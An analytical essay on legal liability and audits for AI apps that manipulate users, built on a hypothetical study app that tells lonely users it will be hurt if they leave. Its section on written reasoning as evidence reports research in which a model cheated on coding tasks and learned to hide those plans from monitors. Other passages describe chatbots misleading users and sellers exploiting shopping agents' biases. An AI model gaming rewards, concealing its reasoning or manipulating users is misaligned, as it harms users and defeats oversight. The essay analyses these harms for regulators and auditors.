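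Bathaee rejects strict liability because a company cannot take precautions against behaviour it cannot foresee. His argument is less persuasive now that companies can foresee the general kind of harm, even if they cannot predict the exact words. The greater difficulty is deciding when strict liability should apply. A car crash is plainly an accident, but a user who spends four hours on a study app may simply be studying, so a strict rule would still need to define a defect or a prohibited effect.

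Suppose a law prohibits messages that a company intends to mislead its users. The four approaches would treat Firm B's conduct before month 3 differently:

| Approach | What the court would examine | Likely result for Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Bathaee | The app's transparency, limits and monitoring | Liable, because nobody monitored an opaque system |
| Ayres and Balkin | What a reasonable company would have foreseen and done | Liable if the legislature accepts an objective standard |
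| Gervais and Nay | Whether the app's behaviour was organised to mislead | Uncertain, because the app was trained for longer use and false claims were only a means |
| Strict liability | Whether a defect or prohibited effect caused harm | No breach of this law, but Firm B must compensate injured users |

Objective standards work best for compensation and for orders to stop, because they do not require a theory of machine minds. Punishment should depend on what people knew or deliberately avoided knowing. Functional intent is most useful for contracts, where the other side needs to rely on the statements a company's system produces.

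### When a company knows something

The support ticket raises a more ordinary problem, which is that different employees may each know part of the truth. A support worker at Firm B knows that the app tells lonely users it will be hurt, and an engineer who has not spoken to the support worker knows that training rewards minutes of use.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by using several cheques at once, and the bank did not report the withdrawals. The appeals court allowed the jury to combine what different employees knew. On that approach, Firm B knew in month 3 both what its app was doing and why.

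Courts are more reluctant to find a guilty mind this way. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another appeals court held that a jury could not combine several employees' innocent knowledge to find that a company had knowingly made false claims. The ticket is therefore good evidence that Firm B had notice of the problem, but it does not prove Firm B meant to deceive anyone.

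A company cannot always protect itself by choosing not to investigate. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), American courts treat someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A manager who cancelled a test because she expected it to show that the app was manipulating users would probably meet this standard, but one who had never thought of testing would not. Gervais and Nay suggest that failing to test an opaque system in a high-risk setting may support an inference of awareness, but a court would need some evidence that the failure was deliberate.

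### A model's written reasoning as evidence

The experiments with pricing agents and with chatbots trained on approval found that the reasoning a model writes before it answers can leave out what drives its behaviour, or give a harmless reason for it. Investigators looking for intent may therefore be unable to rely on this text, even if the study app's log contains a sentence that resembles an incriminating email, such as "She is lonely, so guilt will keep her here."

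Training can also make a model's written reasoning less revealing. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it planned to. When the researchers penalised it for writing down such plans, it learned to hide them and still often cheated. An investigator who read only the reasoning would have overestimated how much the model's behaviour had improved.

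A log with nothing incriminating in it is therefore weak evidence for the defence, especially if the company trained the model on the contents of its logs. An incriminating log is stronger evidence, but mainly of what the company knew or could have found out. The sentence about guilt gave Firm B notice if an employee read it, and otherwise helps to show what routine monitoring would have found. It does not prove that anyone at Firm B shared the aim.

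Treating such sentences as the company's confession could also make matters worse, because companies would have a reason to train models not to write them. OpenAI's experiment suggests that the behaviour could continue without these sentences to reveal it. Courts would do better to rely on tests of what the system does, such as whether it pleads more often with lonely users than with contented ones. *Operational Agency* would also consider the goals a company built into the system, which are easier to verify than a model's account of its own motives.

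### Dividing responsibility between Firm A and Firm B

The sad goodbyes count as Firm B's conduct under almost any of these rules, because the firm sold the app, chose to reward ratings and minutes of use, ran the training and received the complaint. Its contract with Firm A may let it recover some of its losses, but the contract does not reduce what it owes its users.

Firm A has a good defence if it only supplied a general-purpose model. It did not choose the reward or take part in the conversations, so it is closer to Chang's database company than to Workday. AB 316 bars it from blaming the model's autonomy, but lets it present evidence of Firm B's fault. A few changes to the facts would weaken or strengthen its position:

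| Change to the example | Effect on Firm A's position |
|---|---|
| The base model already pleaded with lonely users before Firm B tuned it | Much weaker, because Firm A's own training produced the behaviour |
| Firm A carried out the tuning and could read users' conversations | Weaker, because it helped create the problem and could have found it |
| Firm B forwarded the ticket in month 3, and Firm A continued to host the app unchanged | Weaker from month 3, because Firm A knew and could have acted |
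| Firm A's terms prohibited tuning for minutes of use | Stronger, unless Firm A knew that Firm B was ignoring them |

In the first version, Firm B would still be responsible for releasing the app without adequate tests, since two companies can both be at fault for the same message.

How a court divides the loss between two firms matters most if one of them cannot pay. Suppose a user in California wins a negligence claim against Firm A and Firm B for $100,000 in medical bills and lost earnings and $100,000 for suffering. The jury assigns 80% of the fault to Firm B and 20% to Firm A, and Firm B is bankrupt. California makes each negligent defendant liable for all of the economic loss but only for its own share of the suffering. Firm A would have to pay $120,000, although 20% of the total loss is only $40,000.

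## Which competition-law ideas carry over to manipulation

Firm B faces several possible claims over the study app, but most of them require someone to prove what the app did to its users and why. Competition lawyers and economists have worked on a similar problem with pricing software, and have designed presumptions, tests and audits for conduct that nobody chose. The argument for using these tools against manipulation rests on three claims:

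1. Both harms arise because harmful conduct scores well on a measured goal.
2. In both fields, courts look for a mental element, such as intent, and find none.
3. The tools designed for collusion do not depend on anything peculiar to prices.

Several authors have defended parts of this argument. Michelson uses algorithmic collusion as a case study to help researchers learn to measure other harms of machine learning. *Operational Agency* applies a single method to a cartel, a car crash and a biased hiring tool. It treats a system's goals as evidence of intent, its predictions as evidence of foresight and its safeguards as evidence of care. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) examines whether methods developed against human cartels could also restrain groups of AI agents. None of these works covers chatbots that learn to manipulate their users, so each claim needs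 to be tested for that case.

### A shared cause, but no need for a partner

The claim about measured goals has good support. Calvano and colleagues found that pricing programs earned more by punishing price cuts, and Williams and colleagues found that chatbots won more approval by misleading gullible users. Willis goes further in *Deception by Design*, arguing that systems businesses optimise only for profit will inevitably deceive consumers if deception is profitable. "Inevitably" is probably too strong, since De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative messages can also make users want to leave.

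But a high price is profitable only if rivals keep their prices high too, whereas the study app gains from making a user feel guilty whatever other apps do. More competition might make manipulation worse, because each app would have to work harder to keep users who could easily switch. Helping a new seller enter the market can break up tacit collusion, but it has no obvious value against manipulation.

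*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) describes a case with features of both collusion and manipulation. It involves AI shopping agents, which choose products for consumers and tend to favour those near the top of a list. In a simulation, an online marketplace and six sellers used Q-learning. The marketplace learned how to rank the sellers' products, while the sellers learned how aggressively to word their descriptions and how much to bid for a prominent position.

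After the marketplace and the sellers had both learned to exploit the agent's biases, consumers' benefit (the quality of the chosen product minus its price) was 37% lower than in a fair market. When only the marketplace learned, the benefit fell by 27%. When only the sellers learned, it rose by about 10%, because the better sellers could afford more persuasive descriptions and the marketplace still ranked products by quality.

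The marketplace and the sellers never communicated, and neither needed to know what the other was doing. Affonso calls this collusion, but it also resembles manipulation, since the firms profit by getting around the judgement of an agent the consumer relies on. The agent was a formula based on tests of real language models, so the percentages are only illustrative. Still, the simulation suggests that the learning method behind the pricing experiments can also find and exploit weaknesses in how a decision-maker chooses.

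### Where intent is missing, and where it does not matter

The claim about a missing mental element is only partly true. Bathaee distinguishes legal tests of whether someone wanted a prohibited result, as in American law on market manipulation, from tests of someone's reasons for acting, as in parts of antitrust law. Both can fail when a system is opaque, because its owner may not have foreseen the result and nobody may be able to explain why the system acted as it did. Oxford Law Blogs (2021) makes a similar point about trading algorithms, and Hammond and colleagues note that it may be hard to ascribe any intent to collude to simpler AI systems.

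However, the main reason US price-fixing law does not cover learned collusion is the lack of an agreement, not the lack of intent. Manipulation does not require an agreement, because one company can manipulate a user by itself, and many of the possible claims against Firm B do not require intent either.

These claims do lack evidence. Willis points out that lawyers use records of a plan to mislead as powerful evidence of deception, even where the law does not require intent. If software designed the message, there may be no such record. A company may also send thousands of versions, each to a few people at the moment they are most likely to respond, and an expert cannot recreate those moments with test subjects. Competition experts' methods of proof are therefore more useful for manipulation law than their proposals to extend liability.

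*The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026) argues that existing antitrust law can reach tacit collusion by algorithms, because the assumptions that justify tolerating it between people do not hold for software. If courts accepted this theory, competition law itself would need fewer new tools.

### The missing benchmark

The claim that the tools do not depend on prices is the hardest to defend, because it is unclear what a lonely user would have chosen without the study app's influence. She might have gone to bed, or stayed for ten minutes because she enjoyed the conversation.

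The contrast with prices is smaller in practice, because the competitive price is also unknown in most real markets. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* acknowledges that nobody can measure the extent of collusion directly outside a simulation, since demand is unknown. Whether the hotel passed the earlier regret audit depended on which costs the regulator considered plausible.

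Nearly everyone accepts that a guest is worse off paying more for the same room, but people disagree about which influences on a choice are bad. Michelson classifies an overcharge as a noncomparative harm, meaning one measured against a baseline of well-being. Discrimination, by contrast, involves comparing how people are treated. Manipulation could also be a noncomparative harm, but classifying it that way does not establish what baseline to measure it against.

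Michelson also warns against assuming that similar methods involve similar injustices. Developers use similar predictions to assess defendants for bail and to estimate patients' medical needs, but bail raises questions about equal treatment before the law, and healthcare about access to care. Similarly, regulators can't assume that one measure suits both high prices and sad goodbyes because the same training method can produce both.

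Willis avoids much of this difficulty by considering only deception, because people disagree about where fair persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Deception can be judged against the truth, so the tools should work better against the study app's claim that it will be hurt than against emotional pressure without a false statement.

### What transfers and what breaks

| Tool | What transfers | What breaks |
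|---|---|---|
| Inferring fault from adopting a tool | The firm chose the goal and profits from the result | Companies also measure engagement for harmless reasons |
| Duty to act once warned | The firm can investigate and stop by itself | Users who are successfully misled may never complain |
| Supplier liability | One model can affect many apps | The harm does not depend on apps sharing a supplier |
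| Banned properties | Engineers can test for specific messages | Training can find tactics that are not on the list |
| Outcome audits | A comparison group can replace the competitive price | Helpful influence can look the same as manipulation |
| Certification | Examiners can test how an app treats vulnerable people | Further tuning can undo the result |
| Inquiries without fault | An authority can change a whole industry at once | Existing powers concern harm to competition |

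### Presumptions and warnings

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes treating a firm's use of a reasoning agent as implying an intention to collude. The firm would then have to show, from the agent's behaviour, that the agent does not undermine competition. Because Firm B trained the app on minutes of use, the equivalent rule for manipulation would presume that it intended to manipulate users. That rule goes too far, because a language school might track study time to find out which lessons help, and the rule would treat it like a company planning to deceive people.

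Willis proposes a more limited presumption. If customers entered a transaction with false beliefs about something important, a court would presume that the business that benefited had caused those beliefs, unless the business showed that they came from somewhere else. This is fairer because it starts from evidence that customers were mistaken and presumes causation, not guilt. Firm B might argue that its users had learned from films that computers have feelings, but it would struggle to explain why users of the tuned version believed this more often.

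Willis instead proposes treating profit from customers' confusion as unfair, whatever caused it. That would remove the dispute over films, but it could make a company responsible for a misunderstanding it neither caused nor knew about. The rule would be more reasonable if it applied only after the company had a chance to discover and correct the confusion.

Schwartz (2026), in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms*, would instead give firms a duty of care over how gullible the pricing algorithms they use are. With the study app, the gullible party may be the user. A similar duty would require Firm B to check how its app treats easily influenced people, without presuming anything about its motives.

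A duty to act once warned suits manipulation better than pricing. A hotel manager who learns that her software punishes discounts can leave it running without breaching Section 1. But if Firm B learns that its app is misleading users, it is probably already breaking consumer law, and it can fix the app without waiting for a competitor to act.

However, the duty should not depend on complaints alone. A user who believes that the app needs her is unlikely to report it, and any report that does arrive may be among thousands of routine support requests. A workable rule would give the company a short time to reproduce the reported behaviour, starting when a reasonable company would have recognised the problem. Rules on testing and defective design would still cover harm before that date.

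### One model behind many apps

In pricing cases, the harm can depend on companies sharing a supplier. Fisher (2026), in *New Technologies, Old Assumptions*, argues that courts should prohibit the shared use of pricing tools that raise market prices above the competitive level. A ban on sharing a base model would make little sense for manipulation, because the study app could make its users feel guilty even if no other company used Firm A's model, and many apps built on that model may be harmless.

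A shared model can still spread a weakness. Affonso notes that copies of an AI agent tend to share the same biases, so a trick that works on one will work on millions, whereas human shoppers differ in what sways them. In the simulation, removing the agent's bias towards certain list positions eliminated the harm, even though sellers kept manipulating their descriptions. The developer of a shopping agent may therefore be able to protect consumers more effectively than a regulator policing every seller.

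A supplier that hosts its model can also see patterns that its customers cannot. Suppose 50 companies tune Firm A's hosted model to make people use their apps for longer, and 30 of the apps start pleading with lonely users. Each company might think that its own app is an exception, but Firm A could notice the pattern, warn its customers and change the model. If only one app pleads, that company's tuning is the more likely cause. This is a good reason to give hosting suppliers a duty to collect and share reports. A supplier that releases a model for others to run on their own computers would not have the same information.

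### Lists of banned behaviour

Harrington would ban pricing programs that use rewards and punishments to keep prices high. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning programs can become locked into high prices because of their starting values, even though nobody instructed them to collude. Such programs could escape the ban, and tests that look for punishment can miss them.

A list of banned messages would have the same weakness. If Firm B trained its app to stop making users feel guilty but kept rewarding it for minutes of use, the app might learn to end each session with a cliffhanger. When Williams and colleagues filtered the training data for their booking model, the model changed tactics in much the same way.

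A list of banned statements is still worth having for manipulation. Price matching can be collusive or competitive, but a study app has no good reason to tell a lonely student that it will be hurt if she logs off. Banning a few such statements would block little legitimate speech and give engineers something definite to test. Regulators would need audits to find manipulation that the list missed.

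### Measuring changes in preferences

An outcome audit needs a substitute for the competitive price. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggest one for recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They compare what people come to like under a particular recommender with what they would have liked under a baseline that researchers have some reason to trust.

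One method is to train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model estimates each person's preferences from past choices and predicts how those preferences will change. Running the model with a different recommender then simulates what would happen to the same users, so a company can look for problems before release.

The researchers then use two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is what the user would have come to like if the recommender had picked items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. For each baseline, they calculate:

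distance = Σ (value of the chosen item under current preferences − value of the same item under baseline preferences)

The sum covers every item the user chooses. Suppose a user would initially have rated an angry political video 2 out of 10, but rates it 9 after a month of recommendations. An ordinary engagement measure records the 9. The video adds 7, the difference between the two ratings, to the distance from her initial preferences. If she would have rated it 4 after a month of random recommendations, it adds 5 to the distance from that baseline.

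The researchers tested this on simulated users who adapted their tastes to what they expected to see. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. The table shows how valuable the chosen items were under each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
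| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best on engagement and worst on both baselines, because it led users to like things they would not have valued before. Adding a penalty for these changes in preference largely solved the problem but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it might be significant to a company that sells advertising.

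A real auditor could only estimate people's preferences. When the researchers used estimates, the unpenalised long-term recommender scored a total of 8.91 across the three measures instead of its true 6.33, but it still ranked well below the penalised version. An auditor might therefore be able to tell which of two recommenders is worse without knowing exactly how bad either one is.

The results may not hold for real people. The researchers designed the simulation to reward shifting preferences, and they had to assume a rule linking preferences to choices. A baseline can also penalise good influence, since a student who learns to enjoy algebra from a tutor has also moved away from her initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat a large distance from the baseline as grounds for further investigation.

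Firm B can compare the tuned version of its app with the earlier version. The earlier version is a better baseline than random replies, which would be useless for a chatbot.

### An audit of the study app

Suppose Firm B randomly splits its 2,000 lonely users into two groups of 1,000. One group uses the tuned model and the other the earlier version. After saying goodbye, 620 users of the tuned model stay, compared with 400 users of the earlier version, a difference of 220 users, or 22 percentage points.

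Because Firm B assigned people at random, the groups should be similar in age, loneliness and everything else that affects how long they stay. Chance could account for a few points of the gap, but the true effect is probably between 18 and 26 points. The audit is therefore strong evidence that the tuning made lonely users more likely to stay. Firm B could reach this conclusion without knowing how the model works or what anyone intended.

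The audit does not show whether they stayed because the tuned model pleaded with them or because they enjoyed talking to it more. Firm B could find out by adding a third group that uses the tuned model with its sad goodbyes replaced by ordinary ones. If 430 of that group's 1,000 users stayed, the pleading would account for about 190 of the extra 220, but if 600 stayed, it would account for only about 20.

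The gap also doesn't prove harm, since some users may have spent the extra time on homework they were glad to finish. Firm B would need to follow both groups for longer and compare their sleep, schoolwork and mood. It should also check whether the earlier version had learned to plead, because if it had, 400 would be too high for a neutral baseline.

The result is less useful to a user who sues for compensation. If the tuning drove nobody away, it caused 220 of the 620 users to stay, or about 35%, which is below the usual civil standard of more than one half. But pleading annoys some people, and if 100 users left the tuned model who would have stayed with the earlier one, the tuning must have caused 320 others to stay, or about 52%. The same gap is consistent with both possibilities, so an individual user would need further evidence, such as her own messages.

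Experiments on dark patterns, designs that trick or pressure people into a choice, show that such comparisons work in practice. In slides for California's privacy regulator, Strahilevitz (2022) reports that 11% of a control group accepted a plan, compared with 26% of people who faced a mild dark pattern and 42% of those who faced an aggressive one. Counting people who dropped out as refusals reduces the last figure to 37%. Auditors of the study app would also have to decide how to count users who delete it in irritation.

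Luguri and Strahilevitz, in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, suggest that dark patterns have spread because companies' A-B tests, in which different users see different versions, showed that they were profitable. They argue that similar tests can identify the designs manipulative enough to be unlawful. Many companies could therefore audit themselves by checking the experiments they already run for evidence of manipulation.

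They would also need to test the people most likely to be affected. Strahilevitz found that less educated people were more likely than others to accept the plan when they faced a dark pattern, but not in the control group. The study app affects only one user in fifty, so a gap of 22 points among lonely users is less than half a point across all users. An auditor who sampled the general public would need nearly 200,000 people in each group to detect it reliably, which is more than the app has. If the auditor sampled only lonely users, 100 in each group would probably be enough. A smaller test would also expose fewer vulnerable people to a model that might harm them.

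An audit could measure understanding as well as behaviour. In *Performance-Based Consumer Law*, Willis proposes that regulators set performance standards for whether consumers understand a product or use it suitably. A regulator could require, for example, that 95% of Firm B's users know the app will not suffer if they leave. The company would have a clear target and could choose how to meet it. Such a standard would address deception better than emotional pressure, though.

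### Certification and industry-wide inquiries

Certification is also harder when one company builds a model and another tunes it. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* distinguishes narrow certificates, which might cover one product and one set of instructions, from broad ones, which cover a model in many uses. A broad certificate for Firm A's base model would give little assurance about the study app, because Firm B's tuning could create the problem afterwards. A narrow certificate for the tuned app would be more informative, but Firm B would need a new one whenever it retrained the app.

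That expense might be reasonable for a companion app aimed at children. For an ordinary study app, it would be more practical to require a standard set of tests before each major release and let a regulator inspect the results. The tests would have to include long conversations with simulated vulnerable users.

An inquiry that does not require proof of fault could let an authority impose the same rule on every app, which a case against one company cannot do. If Firm B alone stopped rewarding minutes of use, it might lose users to apps that continued. A common rule would remove that disadvantage. The authority could also compare apps to find out which training methods lead to pleading.

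The British power to investigate markets does not quite fit manipulation, because it requires harm to competition. Apps that compete fiercely for lonely users' attention might harm those users without weakening competition. Lawmakers who wanted to adapt the power would need to give a consumer regulator a similar one that it could use when harm to users is widespread.

### Whether liability discourages testing

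Rules that depend on knowledge can make ignorance profitable. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance that tuning will teach the app to manipulate people and cause $1 million of harm, and that a $20,000 test would catch the problem 80% of the time. Suppose also that fixing it would cost Firm B $300,000 in lost revenue. The company's expected costs would be:

| Firm B must pay for | Without the test | With the test |
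|---|---|---|
| Only harm it knew about | $0 | $44,000 |
| Harm that a reasonable test would have prevented | $80,000 | $44,000 |
| All harm, whatever it knew | $100,000 | $64,000 |

The $44,000 is the cost of the test plus the expected cost of the repair, which has an 8% chance of being needed. If Firm B is liable only for what it knows, it saves money by not testing. Under either of the other rules, testing is cheaper. This is a strong argument against making actual knowledge a condition of ordinary compensation.

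These figures assume that Firm B pays for all the harm it is liable for. Willis notes that consumers under-report deception and that contracts often prevent them from suing. If victims recovered less than about 55% of what they were owed, skipping the test would be cheaper under all three rules. Regulators would then need to require testing directly or impose penalties large enough to make up for the claims that nobody brings.

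Knowledge can still justify a heavier punishment, but the law should protect companies that look for problems and fix them. Competition law offers immunity to cartel members who report the cartel, and the CMA granted it to GB eye in the poster case. Immunity works partly because each member fears that another will confess first. Firm B has no co-conspirator who could report it, so a promise of leniency alone might not persuade it to come forward. It would be better to reduce penalties for a company that tests regularly, reports what it finds and acts quickly, and to treat a failure to test as evidence of carelessness.

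### Whether liability discourages helpful persuasion

Liability for effects creates the opposite risk, that companies will remove helpful features. Suppose Firm B adds truthful reminders about upcoming exams, and the number of users who stay after saying goodbye rises from 400 to 500 out of 1,000. An auditor who looked only at the increase might suspect manipulation. If the increase alone made Firm B liable, the company would have good reason to drop the reminders.

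A company should therefore have to explain a large gap, but the gap alone should not decide whether it broke the law. Firm B could defend its reminders by showing that the dates were right and that students who stayed did better in their exams. It would have no comparable explanation for telling users that the app will be hurt. Some companies would still abandon useful features to avoid an investigation, so regulators should publish examples of persuasion they consider acceptable.

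Audits can also give companies a new metric to optimise. If regulators judged the study app by how readily it let users leave, Firm B might train it to end every conversation as soon as someone said goodbye. That would be an improvement for most users, but a lonely user's goodbye may be a sign that she is thinking of suicide. The app should then encourage her to keep talking while it directs her to help. Auditors would have to assess such conversations separately and count letting her leave as a failure.
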